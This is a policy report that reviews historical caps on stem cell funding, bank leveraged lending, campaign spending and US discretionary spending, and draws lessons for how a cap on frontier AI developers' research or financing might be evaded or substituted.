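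The two studies conflict less than it seems. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers worldwide in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a delay in those years hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. By the end of 2001, 442 papers by American authors had cited the citation study's core articles. Given how few papers Vakili and colleagues found, most of those 442 can't have reported experiments on human embryonic stem cells. The citation study's weakness is therefore that it measures interest in a wider area of biology.

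The policy had a clearer effect on the work it targeted, the creation of new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that Americans did less of this work, but Vakili and colleagues estimated the reduction at only about 6% relative to other American research in the field.

Legal restrictions on the research itself seem to have had a much larger effect. Countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, such as Germany and Italy, typically banned research on human embryonic stem cells. They contributed to 11% of papers in that field but 25% of papers on RNA interference. The countries differ in other ways, including public attitudes, but the contrast suggests that prohibiting an activity restricts it more than removing one of its funders.

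### The replacement money

Some private money was available from the start, because Geron continued to fund Thomson. Other private sources took years to develop. Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, which awarded its first grants, about $1.8 million in total, in 2005 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy, though nobody has exact figures.

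In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. That averages $300 million a year, more than 12 times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. The measure gave priority to embryonic research but also allowed funding for other kinds.

The vote came 39 months after Bush's announcement, and research grants took longer. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005, 52 months after the announcement. Connecticut, Illinois and Massachusetts also started programmes in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008. States provided $250 million in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues. Furman and colleagues caution that even by then, researchers had received only a limited part of the state-approved money in grants.

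State money therefore can't explain why American research began to recover in 2004. Private donations, foreign partners and the growing federal grants are better explanations. Publications in states with and without their own programmes followed similar trends until about 2007. Publications then rose quickly in the states that had started early and fell in those with no programme. Some of this growth may have come from scientists moving to California or Massachusetts.

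Furman and colleagues estimate an average shortfall of about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities had almost fully recovered after 2003, while the others were still behind in 2007. This fits the researchers' interviews, which suggested that the restriction mattered less where private money was easy to raise.

Americans also continued their research by working with foreign partners. Papers by Americans and foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, most often from a country with permissive rules. Some of these countries were building up their own research. Israel and Singapore each contributed to 4% of the world's papers in the field, compared with 1% in RNA interference. In interviews for another study, researchers in China, India and Brazil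 said that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the restriction increased total funding by provoking states, companies and donors to step in. This is plausible for California, whose programme was far larger than the federal one. But the field was promising enough that some of the money might have come anyway, and the NIH might have spent more without the restriction.

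### After the reversal in 2009

President Obama lifted the restriction on 9 March 2009. Federal grants could now pay for work on hundreds of newer lines, but the 1995 law still barred federal money for creating them, as Johnson and Williams explain. NIH approved the first new lines that December, and its registry had 200 by February 2013.

It is hard to tell how much the reversal helped. The main counts by Vakili and colleagues end in 2010, too soon to show much. Researchers had also learned in 2007 to turn human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic ones, an alternative that destroyed no embryos. Lawsuits and political disputes kept the future of federal funding uncertain after 2009. Comparing research before and after the reversal would not separate its effect from those of these other changes.

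### Why legal substitutes didn't prevent the delay

Researchers could legally replace every dollar that the policy withheld, but they still seem to have lost time. The formula at the start of this report uses a single share for substitution, but that share can change from year to year. If replacement money takes three years to arrive and then covers everything, the share is zero for three years and 100% afterwards. Over seven years, the cap would prevent 43% of the work that would have exceeded it, even though it restricts nothing after the third year.

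Besides getting money late, scientists had too few good lines, bought duplicate equipment and didn't know at first how strictly NIH would apply its rules. The studies can't separate these causes. But federal spending was rising from zero while American research fell behind, so a simple loss of income is unlikely to explain the lag. The shortage of usable lines and uncertainty about the rules probably mattered more than they would have after an ordinary budget cut.

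A frontier AI developer could probably replace lost money much faster. University scientists have no product to sell, and a new public funder has to hire staff, invite applications and judge them before it can pay anyone. A developer can use its revenue or go to investors who already know the company. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November 2026, and leading Chinese developers found other backers after losing American ones. The delay therefore seems more likely to be months than three years, at least for developers with good access to capital.

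Lost funding is harder to replace in AI because the sums are larger. A few donors could make up for a missing $24 million, but hardly anyone could replace the $45 billion that OpenAI was on track to burn in 2026. A funding cap that excluded OpenAI's largest investors could leave a gap for much longer. A short delay could also matter more, since a developer that lost six months might lose its whole lead over its closest rival.

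Uncertainty about a funding limit could slow spending or speed it up. Stem cell researchers who didn't know the rules tended to wait, because a mistake could endanger their university's other grants. An AI developer with plenty of cash might instead rush to sign contracts before a cap took effect. It would have more reason to wait if a violation could make it lose something worth more than the extra research, such as government contracts or access to chips.

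## The 2013 guidance against risky bank lending

In March 2013, three US bank regulators issued guidance meant to restrain lending to heavily indebted companies. The largest banks cut back, but mainly after the regulators clarified the guidance in November 2014. Other lenders expanded and borrowed more from banks.

### What the regulators wanted

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, or will have once it takes the loan. Companies often use the money to buy another business or pay their shareholders. A bank typically arranges the loan and shares it with other lenders, which is called syndication.

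Lenders compare a company's debt with its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), which is roughly what the business makes before it pays its lenders and its taxes. A company with $450 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 4.5. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, common definitions of a leveraged loan include total debt above four times EBITDA, or senior debt (the debt a company must repay first) above three times EBITDA.

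The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The agencies had seen rapid growth in leveraged lending, more unregulated investors, and loan contracts that gave lenders little protection. They told banks to set their own limits on this lending and to check that borrowers could repay. They also warned that debt above six times earnings "raises concerns for most industries".

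The 2013 guidance warned banks against risky loans but didn't ban them. Regulators added that they might find a bank with poor controls to be engaging in unsafe practices. A bank that kept making such loans couldn't know how serious the consequences might be.

Banks could also relabel a risky loan as a safer one, because the regulators measured debt after planned asset sales. Suppose a company has $700 million of debt and $100 million of earnings, a ratio of 7. If it plans to repay $150 million of the debt by selling assets that contribute little to earnings, the ratio drops to 5.5, even though the company gets the same loan today and the sale may never happen.

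### From publication to compliance

Banks seemed to take little notice of the guidance at first. The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, found that the riskiest loans, those above six times earnings, rose from about 15% of new large corporate loans before the guidance to about 33% roughly a year later, according to Hogan Lovells (2015), a law firm.

On 7 November 2014, the regulators answered banks' questions about the guidance. Mondaq's *Update on Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2014) explains that the regulators would not treat six times earnings as a "bright line" for judging a loan and would look at other features too. But according to the Federal Reserve, a bank could not leave a loan out of the leveraged category merely because the borrower wasn't using it for a purpose such as a takeover. Banks also had to apply the guidance to loans they bought from others, loans they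 made in order to sell, and loans made by non-bank companies in the same group.

The 2013 text had already mentioned subsidiaries, purchased loans and loans for resale, so the clarification mostly removed excuses rather than adding limits. Even so, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators issued clarifications.

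The most likely explanation is that banks responded once they believed supervisors would hold them to the guidance. Timing alone can't prove this, since interest rates and loan demand were changing too. But the effect was strongest at the banks that supervisors watched most closely, which is hard to explain by a general change in the market. An AI developer might likewise ignore a spending cap until a regulator questioned its accounts, so a study of the cap's first year could miss its effect.

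### Who lent instead

The same three economists had described the shift in *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog. They used DealScan, a commercial database of syndicated loans, to follow new loans in each quarter from the start of 2011. They looked only at term loans, which a company borrows as a fixed sum, and left out credit lines, which it can draw on when it needs money.

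The regulators had let each bank choose its own definition of a leveraged loan, so the researchers needed one they could apply to every lender. They counted a loan as leveraged if its interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to one another. This cutoff was conservative, since other lenders used 1.5 points.

They then compared types of lender. The banks that the Federal Reserve supervised most closely, because their failure might endanger the financial system, reduced their leveraged lending more than other banks did. Non-banks, such as private equity firms, increased theirs.

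A cutoff based on interest rates can make risky lending appear to fall when it hasn't. If rates fell across the market, a loan at 2.6 points above LIBOR might become one at 2.4 points and drop out of the count, even though the borrower was as indebted as before. That would have lowered the figures for both banks and non-banks. The non-banks' figures rose, so cheaper credit probably doesn't explain the banks' decline.

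Non-banks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance. Kim and colleagues suggest that non-banks may have used this money for their own leveraged lending, but do not claim to have traced it through to the final borrowers. If so, some of the risk that had left the banks returned to them through their loans to non-banks. The researchers found no evidence that non-banks had laxer lending standards, so the leveraged loans may have been about as safe as before.

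The regulators had partly foreseen this route. In the 2013 guidance, they said a bank's definition of leveraged lending should cover its loans to intermediaries that held leveraged loans. But a bank can still make a loan that it counts as leveraged. The warning about six times earnings concerned the final borrower's debts, and a fund with modest debts can lend to companies that owe far more.

### Whether companies borrowed less

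The evidence is stronger for a change in who lent than for a loss of credit to companies. In the 2016 analysis, total leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then declined, as did its share of all corporate term loans. This suggests that non-banks did not replace everything that banks stopped lending. However, the totals include refinancing, in which a company swaps an old loan for a new one, so they would fall if fewer companies refinanced, even if no company lost credit it already had.

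The Office of Financial Research, by contrast, found that the volume of leveraged loans kept rising after the guidance. The two findings are compatible if the office was counting all outstanding loans, because that total grows whenever new borrowing exceeds repayments. The blog post's figures cover only new lending in each quarter.

Comparing banks with non-banks can't show how much total lending fell, because loans that moved from banks to non-banks would make the fall look larger than it was. Comparing capped AI developers with uncapped ones would overstate a fall in research in the same way if research moved from the first group to the second.

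Even if investment funds had taken over all the lending that banks gave up, the regulators might have partly succeeded, because a fund's investors lose money first when a loan goes bad, and depositors are better protected. Someone who wanted to stop the loans altogether would have gained almost nothing. A limit on bank lending meant to slow AI would likewise achieve little if other lenders replaced the banks, because chips provide the same computing power whoever pays for them.

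### The withdrawal

In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send such rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them, but the three regulators had never sent this one. The finding gave banks good reason to doubt how firmly supervisors could enforce the guidance.

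The OCC and the FDIC rescinded both the guidance and the 2014 clarification on 5 December 2025. They called the guidance overly restrictive and objected that it covered some loans to financially strong companies (OCC, 2025). They also justified the repeal by saying that the guidance had caused a significant loss of market share by banks and significant growth among lenders outside the regulators' reach. The agencies were defending their decision, but their account of this shift agrees with the earlier research.

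Banks now decide for themselves what counts as a leveraged loan, and the principles that replaced the guidance contain no numerical benchmark for debt, such as six times earnings. The Federal Reserve had not joined the withdrawal when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* was published. Because the Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of the largest banks, those banking groups had less freedom than the announcement suggested.

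### Applying the ratio to data centres

A rule like the 2013 guidance would be awkward to apply to AI projects. A developer that loses money has no positive earnings to compare with its debt, so banks would need another test. A company that rents out its own data centre does have earnings. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, lenders provide $8 billion, and the site earns $1.2 billion a year before interest and taxes. Its debt is 6.7 times earnings. To keep debt to six times earnings, the owner could borrow only $7.2 billion and would need another $800 million from shareholders. That would make the project a little harder to finance but wouldn't stop it.

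The regulators also said in 2013 that they didn't want to discourage well-structured loans secured on particular assets, which banks could judge separately. A loan secured on chips might count as one of these. A limit meant to slow AI would therefore have to cover data centres and chips explicitly instead of relying on a general debt ratio.

### Private credit as the substitute

Private credit is lending by investment funds and similar firms, which use investors' money instead of bank deposits. It had grown into a $1.8 trillion industry by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *US Fed seeks details on US banks' exposure to private credit firms*. It has already entered AI through deals such as SpaceX's $40 billion one with Apollo. If a government limited bank loans to data centres, these firms would be the obvious lenders to replace the banks.

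Many private credit funds would still need banks. At the end of 2025, one of the large ones, Blackstone Private Credit Fund, had 70 cents of debt for every dollar of investors' money. A fund with that ratio could make a $10 billion data-centre loan with about $4.1 billion of borrowed money and $5.9 billion from investors. If banks supplied all the borrowed money, the limit would have replaced $10 billion of direct bank lending with $4.1 billion of indirect bank lending, and the data centre would still have its full loan.

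US banks had lent almost $300 billion to private-credit providers by June 2025, according to Moody's figures in VCCircle's *Private credit strains ripple through Wall Street as investors grow wary*. They had also lent $285 billion to private equity funds and promised the two groups a further $340 billion that they had not yet drawn. With that much credit available, private lenders could probably replace bank loans to ordinary data centres fairly quickly.

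To close this route, a regulator would have to restrict bank loans to funds according to what the funds then did with the money, which requires information that regulators don't yet have. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, but that insight into the market remains limited. *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in October 2026 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that officials needed more information. Days later, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was examining how several banks valued their private-credit loans, which is easier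 than establishing which data centre a loan to a fund eventually paid for.

American policy has also been moving towards more bank lending. In March 2026, regulators proposed lowering capital requirements, which set how much of its shareholders' money a bank must hold against possible losses. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* expects the changes to help banks both lend to private funds and compete with them. Volkova (2026), in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*, says some of the proposals could make it more attractive for banks to finance or hold private-credit assets. A limit on banks' direct loans to AI projects would push business towards private funds, which these proposals would make cheaper for banks to finance.

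### Where size could make a limit bind

Private credit may struggle to replace banks on the largest AI projects. In early 2026, investors asked to withdraw $1.2 billion from HPS Corporate Lending Fund, the flagship private-credit fund of the world's largest asset manager. That was 9.3% of its net assets, so the fund had about $13 billion in total. SpaceX's deal with Apollo was three times as large as the entire fund. If a fund of that size limited each project to 2% of its net assets, it could contribute about $260 million, and a $40 billion project would need more than 150 such funds. Very large firms such as Apollo can raise such sums, but few lenders can.

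AI developers' total demand for financing is also large compared with the private-credit industry. OpenAI's July 2026 plan included $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure over five years. If private lenders financed half of that, directly or through OpenAI's suppliers, they would need $428 billion, nearly a quarter of the industry's size in April 2026. Other developers would compete for the same money. Private credit could grow, and companies can also sell bonds, so the industry's size isn't a firm limit on borrowing. But the leveraged-loan market differed in that it consisted of many separate borrowers, and a new lender could enter it one modest loan at a time.

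A data centre also ties up money for years, while investors in some funds can ask for theirs back every quarter. The HPS fund paid out only $620 million of the $1.2 billion requested, because its managers can limit withdrawals to 5% a quarter. The limit protects the fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry but may put off new investors. Pension schemes and insurers can usually wait longer, so they are better suited to lending for data centres.

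Bank lending and private credit can shrink together. In early 2026, JPMorgan marked down some of its loans to private-credit funds after reviewing the funds' exposure to software companies. VCCircle reports that the markdowns would reduce the bank's lending to the funds. The software companies were a concern partly because AI might disrupt their business. Rapid AI progress could therefore weaken some of the lenders that might otherwise finance the next data centres.

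The Federal Reserve's financial stability report called the risks from these withdrawals limited and manageable, but said continued withdrawals could reduce credit for riskier borrowers, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *الاحتياطي الفيدرالي*. A limit on bank loans would therefore bind most when private lenders were also short of money, and smaller data-centre companies without a strong tenant or guarantor would probably be affected first. At other times, the main effect might be a higher interest rate. An extra percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs $100 million a year, which could stop a marginal project but would hardly deter a developer that expected its next model to bring in billions.

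## Limits on election campaign spending and donations

Election law limits what candidates spend and what they raise, and some governments have applied the limits unevenly enough for researchers to measure their effects. Tighter limits reduced reported spending in Britain and led more candidates to run in Brazil. In France they had no detectable effect on their own, because few candidates came near them. In the United States, where the courts allow limits on donations but rarely on spending, a lot of money has moved to groups that candidates don't control.

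### Buckley v. Valeo

Congress tightened the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Investigators had found that President Nixon's aides asked milk producers to reaffirm a $2 million campaign pledge before he announced higher milk subsidies. The new law let a donor give a candidate at most $1,000 per election and limited what candidates and their supporters could spend.

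In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on donations and struck down most of the limits on spending. It reasoned that nearly every way of reaching voters costs money, so a cap on spending also caps how much a campaign can say. A limit on donations restricts speech less, because a donor can show support with a small gift and campaign in other ways. It also has a stronger justification, because it reduces the risk that a politician will trade a decision for a large donation.

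American law allows caps on donations to a candidate but not on the candidate's spending. This favours candidates who don't need outside money, just as a cap on outside funding favours AI developers who don't need it. A rich candidate may spend an entire fortune on the campaign, while a poorer one has to raise the money through donations small enough to fall within the cap.

The government can still offer money to candidates who accept a spending limit. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) reports that presidential candidates and candidates for state office in 14 states have this option. Such a limit is unlikely to restrain the biggest spenders, because a candidate who expects to raise $200 million has little reason to take $80 million and promise to spend no more. If a government offered AI developers cheap chips in return for a cap on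 research, the richest developers would be the most likely to refuse.

*Buckley* protects campaign spending because the spending pays for speech. A cap on AI research would not obviously face the same obstacle, though developers might argue in court that training a model is a form of expression.

### The hydraulic argument

The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan made the best-known case against these limits in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999). They argued that political money, like water, flows into another channel when a law blocks one, because donors still care about what the government does. The new channel may be worse, since voters can punish a candidate for a dishonest advertisement but can't vote against an independent group.

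They also objected to *Buckley*'s combination of unlimited spending by candidates and limits on what each donor can give. Raising $1 million takes at least 100 donors if the limit is $10,000 and at least 1,000 if it is $1,000, so a lower limit may make politicians spend more time on fundraising without reducing how much money they want.

A 2002 law banned the national parties from accepting donations of unlimited size for general party work. The parties had raised about $500 million this way in the 2001–2002 election cycle. In the next cycle, independent groups known as 527s, after a section of the tax code, raised around $400 million for federal elections, more than twice as much as before. This fits the hydraulic argument, but similar totals don't prove that the same donors moved their money. The 2004 presidential election was also bitterly contested and would have attracted more money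 anyway.

Independent groups grew much more after 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that they could accept unlimited donations if they spent the money independently of candidates. In the 2023–2024 cycle, political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, took in over $15.7 billion and the parties $2.7 billion, according to the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The PAC total overstates the independent groups' share because it includes committees that give limited sums to candidates or pass on other people's donations.

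Even so, the growth was far larger than the $500 million that the 2002 law had blocked, so most of it must have had other causes, such as costlier campaigns and the 2010 ruling itself. The American record supports the claim that donors move money to the least restricted channel. It doesn't show that limits leave the total unchanged, because nobody knows what donors would have given without them.

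### Brazil's limits for mayors

Brazil introduced new limits for mayoral elections in 2015. In most towns, the limit was 70% of the highest amount a mayoral candidate had spent there in 2012. In small towns, it could not be lower than R$100,000. Both rules gave a limit of R$100,000 where the top spender in 2012 had spent about R$143,000. Officials then adjusted the two amounts for inflation over different periods, so the limit jumped at that level of 2012 spending.

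*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) used this jump to compare towns whose earlier campaigns had cost almost the same but whose new limits differed. Where the limit was stricter, more candidates ran, and they were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. Mayors were also less likely to win re-election. A likely reason is that sitting mayors are already well known, and challengers have a better chance when they can't be outspent by much.

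Brazil's limits were tight because the percentage rule set them well below what a candidate in the town had recently spent. A regulator could also set each AI developer's cap as a percentage of its past spending, but the base year would have to end before anyone expected the rule. Otherwise, a developer could spend more now to get a higher limit later. Brazil's candidates could not do this because they had spent their money three years before the law.

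More candidates can also offset some or all of the saving. If a limit cuts each candidate's spending from R$100,000 to R$80,000 but the number of candidates rises from three to four, the town's total spending rises from R$300,000 to R$320,000. An equal cap for every AI company could also raise total spending by drawing in new companies.

The election results are better evidence than the candidates' accounts that the limits constrained spending, because candidates might have hidden some of theirs. Off-the-books campaign money is an old problem in Brazil. If hidden money had fully replaced what the limits removed, however, stricter limits would hardly have changed who ran and who won. The results don't show how much real spending fell.

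### More than a century of British limits

Britain has limited parliamentary candidates' spending since the 1880s. The limit depends on the number of voters and on whether the constituency is a borough (mostly urban) or a county (mostly rural). Parliament has changed the formula many times, often by different amounts for the two types.

In 1929, for example, the borough limit rose from five old pence (240 to the pound) per voter to six, while the county limit stayed at seven. For a constituency with 48,000 voters, this raised the limit from £1,000 to £1,200 in a borough and left it at £1,400 in a county. If spending then rose faster in boroughs than in similar counties, the increase in the borough limit is the likely cause.

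Fouirnaies (2021), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, applied this reasoning to the reforms between 1885 and 2019, using the accounts of more than 70,000 candidates. When the limit rose by £10,000 (adjusted for inflation), spending rose by about £4,400 to £6,400, depending on the statistical controls. Most of the extra money went on advertising. Spending rose by less than the limit, presumably because some candidates had no more money or did not want to spend more.

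Conservative candidates made much more use of higher limits than Labour candidates did. One version of the analysis implies that for each extra £10,000 allowed, a Conservative candidate spent about £5,800 more and a Labour candidate about £1,800 more.

Higher limits also reduced the number of candidates, by between 0.04 and 0.17 for each £10,000. Some of the reforms were large. The one in 1918 cut the average county limit by about £107,000 after adjusting for inflation. If the effect is proportional, the lowest estimate implies 0.4 more candidates in each county seat.

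The evidence on incumbents is weaker. In most versions of the analysis, a higher limit appears to help them, typically by less than one percentage point of the vote per £10,000. In one version that allows for regional trends, the estimate is 0.35 points with a standard error of 0.38, so the true effect could easily be zero. The advantage to individual incumbents also disappears once the analysis accounts for how competitive the seat was before.

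The accounts leave out some campaigning. Fouirnaies names three gaps:

- Auditors can check an advertising bill against a receipt, but they can hardly check how many hours a campaign worker put in for a given salary.
- Spending before the election is called does not count, so a party can distribute leaflets a year early.
- The limits apply to candidates, not their parties, and a party's material counts only if it names the candidate.

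He argues that such gaps probably stay about the same within a constituency from one election to the next, so they shouldn't distort comparisons over time. This is only partly convincing, because a tighter limit gives candidates more reason to use the gaps. Real campaigning may therefore have fallen less than reported spending. But creative accounting can't explain why the number of candidates also changed.

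British limits also seem to have become looser relative to what candidates want to spend. An article published by CEPR, a network of economists, reports that candidates spent 75% of the legal maximum on average between 1885 and 1911, but only a third of it in recent years. Total spending by candidates fell from as much as 20,000 times the average adult income in the 19th century to about 500 times, and the article names the limits as a key reason. But the limits can bind only a minority of candidates now that the average candidate spends a third of the maximum. Some campaigning has also moved to the national parties.

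### A limit that few candidates reached

In 1990, France introduced spending limits for local elections in districts with at least 9,000 inhabitants. In 1995, it began to reimburse candidates in the same districts for up to half the limit, provided they spent their own money and won more than 5% of the vote. Broberg and colleagues compared districts just above 9,000 with districts just below, which had neither rule but were otherwise similar.

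After 1995, incumbents in elections to departmental councils were 14.5 percentage points less likely to win re-election in districts just above the threshold for spending limits and reimbursement than in districts just below it. The limits probably did not cause this difference, because the researchers found no such effect in the elections of 1992 and 1994, when the limits applied without reimbursement. Few candidates came close to the limit. In districts just above the threshold, the average candidate spent 19% of the limit and the average incumbent spent 40%.

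Reimbursement changed behaviour far more, as many candidates began to contribute almost exactly half the limit, the most they could claim back. The 1995 law also cut the limits by 30%. The table combines the two changes to estimate how actual spending changed, ignoring inflation.

| Candidates in districts just above the line | Share of limit spent, 1992–1994 | Share of limit spent, 1998–2001 | Estimated change in spending |
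|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 35% | up 29% |
| Incumbents | 40% | 52% | down 9% |
| Previous runners-up | 29% | 46% | up 11% |
| Candidates absent from the previous election | 15% | 33% | up 54% |

The limit fell by 30%, but average spending rose by about 29%. A government that capped spending on AI research while subsidising chips could get a similar result, in which the leading developers spend less and everyone else spends more.

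Part of the French increase may reflect better reporting, since candidates gained nothing by declaring every expense before 1995 but could get refunds for declared expenses afterwards. Hidden spending could also have made the earlier limits seem less restrictive than they were, though a serious violation could mean up to ten years in prison. Districts below the line didn't have to report spending, so the researchers could compare election results across the line but not budgets.

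The findings on French limits are consistent with the British and Brazilian findings. Broberg and colleagues suggest that the limits in Britain and Brazil had an effect because they were tighter. They also found no effect in French municipal elections, even with reimbursement. Candidates for mayor in those elections run with a list of colleagues who can share the costs and campaign for free.

### Who asked for the advertisement

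A limit on donations would be useless if a donor could pay a candidate's bills instead. American law therefore counts spending as a donation if the spender coordinates it with the candidate. The regulations define coordination as acting "in cooperation, consultation or concert with" the candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion.

A supporter can give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. They can also spend $1 million on advertisements, provided the campaign has no part in them. If the campaign chooses when the advertisements run, the $1 million may count as an illegal donation.

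Some campaigns get around the rule against coordinating with outside groups by posting video footage and preferred messages on public websites, where friendly groups can find them. These groups still have to guess a little at what the campaign wants, and they may produce worse advertisements than the campaign would have. The rule therefore makes outside money less useful even when it doesn't stop the spending.

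A similar test could apply to AI research done outside a capped company. Formula One's cap covers work moved to sister companies, but an AI developer could also benefit from laboratories it doesn't own. A regulator could count outside research towards the developer's cap if the developer requested it, chose its direction or saw the results before the public did. Research released to everyone at the same time would not count. Developers could still publish lists of problems they want others to solve, much as campaigns post their footage.

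### The 2026 decision on party spending

Political parties could coordinate spending with their candidates only up to limits that depended on the office and the voting-age population, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) by the FEC, which enforces federal election law. In 2026 a national party committee could spend up to $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate.

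On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down these limits 6–3. It overruled its 2001 decision, which had upheld them as a way to stop donors from using parties to evade the limits on donations to candidates. The Trump administration had refused to defend the limits, so the Court appointed a lawyer to do so.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that three other safeguards were enough: the existing limits on donations to candidates, the requirement that parties disclose what they receive and spend, and the rule that a donation to a party counts as a donation to a candidate if the donor earmarks it for that candidate. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely in state elections, and that no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged there.

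Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, described how a donor could now get around the $7,000 limit. A presidential candidate can set up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the party's 50 state branches. One donor can then write a single cheque for:

7,000 + 44,300 + (50 × 10,000) = $551,300

A donor may give $7,000 to the candidate, $44,300 to the national party and $10,000 to each state branch. The state branches can pass their money to the national party, sometimes on the same day, and the national party can now use it to pay the candidate's bills. Every payment is within its limit, but the candidate can benefit from nearly 79 times what the donor may give directly.

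The majority replied that any agreement to steer the money to the candidate would break the earmarking rule. Kagan argued that nobody needs an agreement, because everyone can see where the money will go. The majority accepted that a donor may expect this but held that an expectation is not enough. Kagan's arithmetic shows that the route exists, but not how often donors will use it to buy favours. The states' experience on that question is somewhat reassuring.

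A funding cap that covered only money earmarked for AI would have the same weakness, because investors could still buy ordinary shares in a group such as SpaceX.

The ruling may also draw money back from independent groups. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, a note from the law firm Skadden, think donors may now find the national parties more attractive. That would be the hydraulic argument in reverse, with money returning to a channel once its limit is removed. The decision left in place the limits on coordination by outside groups.

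### Why limits on outside groups matter

If candidates face a limit and their allies don't, money can go to the allies instead. Britain has therefore limited national spending by parties and outside campaigners since 2000, and it doesn't allow paid political advertising on television. France bans campaign advertising on television and radio. Canada limits spending by outside groups during elections, and its Supreme Court upheld those limits in 2004. British donors have fewer outlets for their money than American donors, who can give millions to an independent group after reaching the limit for a candidate.

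Britain's limit on outside groups is probably one reason its campaigns remain cheap, but the three quasi-experiments don't test this, because each compares districts within one country under the same rules for outside groups. Britain also has shorter campaigns and smaller constituencies than the United States. Still, such a limit restricts a channel through which money has visibly flowed in American campaigns.

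Limits that cover outside groups as well as candidates restrict more freedom. A rule that stops a billionaire from funding a candidate's allies can also stop a charity from criticising the candidate's policies. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on research by universities, start-ups and cloud companies as well as frontier developers. It would prevent more substitution but also restrict many organisations that pose little danger.

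### Deadlines, fixed contests and public accounts

Campaign advertisements are useful only before the election, so a candidate who can't buy one in the last week because of a spending limit can't make up for it later. AI development has no such deadline, so an annual cap may only delay the work. A developer that reaches its cap in December can run its next experiment in January under the new year's allowance.

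The short campaign also makes the accounts easier to check, because a British candidate has to account for only a few weeks of spending. However, earlier spending does not count toward the limit. A cap on AI research would have to apply continuously, and auditors would have to follow projects that take several years and serve several products.

In an election, the candidates, the seat and the number of winners are also fixed, so a regulator knows whose spending to count. Frontier developers, by contrast, can merge, split or move abroad, and a company that nobody had thought to regulate may train a leading model. As in Formula One, a cap also needn't spoil an election, because someone wins however little the candidates spend.

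British candidates file spending accounts that their opponents can read. A rival who sees ten thousand leaflets can ask why the accounts list only two thousand. AI developers can't easily see one another's experiments, and even Anthropic's published accounts wouldn't let a competitor distinguish spending on a training run from spending on work for customers.

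## Caps on US federal discretionary spending since 2011

In 2011, Congress capped discretionary spending for ten years. It later raised the caps in four two-year agreements, and the Defense Department paid some of its ordinary costs from a war budget exempt from the caps. The caps held spending down for a few years, but from 2018 they were higher than the original ones.

### The Budget Control Act

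Discretionary spending is money that Congress grants each year for purposes such as the armed forces and scientific research. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, mostly continues without a yearly vote. After the 2008 financial crisis, the federal deficit averaged 9% of the economy for three years. The Budget Control Act came out of a dispute over whether to let the government borrow more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

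The Act limited discretionary funding in each fiscal year (ending 30 September) from 2012 to 2021. If Congress exceeded a limit, the president had to cancel the excess through sequestration, an automatic cut across all programmes the law didn't exempt. Congress meant sequestration mainly as a threat, because both parties dislike cuts that ignore priorities.

The Act also set up a joint committee of the House and Senate to find further savings. The caps would fall if Congress didn't pass a committee plan to save at least $1.2 trillion. The committee never agreed on a plan, so from 2013 the caps fell by roughly $90 billion a year, with separate limits for defence and non-defence spending.

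Congress softened the first of these reductions and delayed it from January to March 2013. Automatic cuts were then made to discretionary programmes, for the only time under the Act. In later years Congress could choose what to cut, as long as it stayed within the lower caps.

### Four agreements to raise the caps

Each agreement raised the caps for two years. This table gives the increases in billions of dollars.

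| Agreement | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014: 22 defence, 22 other | 2015: 9 defence, 9 other |
| 2015 | 2016: 25 defence, 25 other | 2017: 15 defence, 15 other |
| 2018 | 2018: 80 defence, 63 other | 2019: 85 defence, 68 other |
| 2019 | 2020: 90 defence, 78 other | 2021: 81 defence, 72 other |

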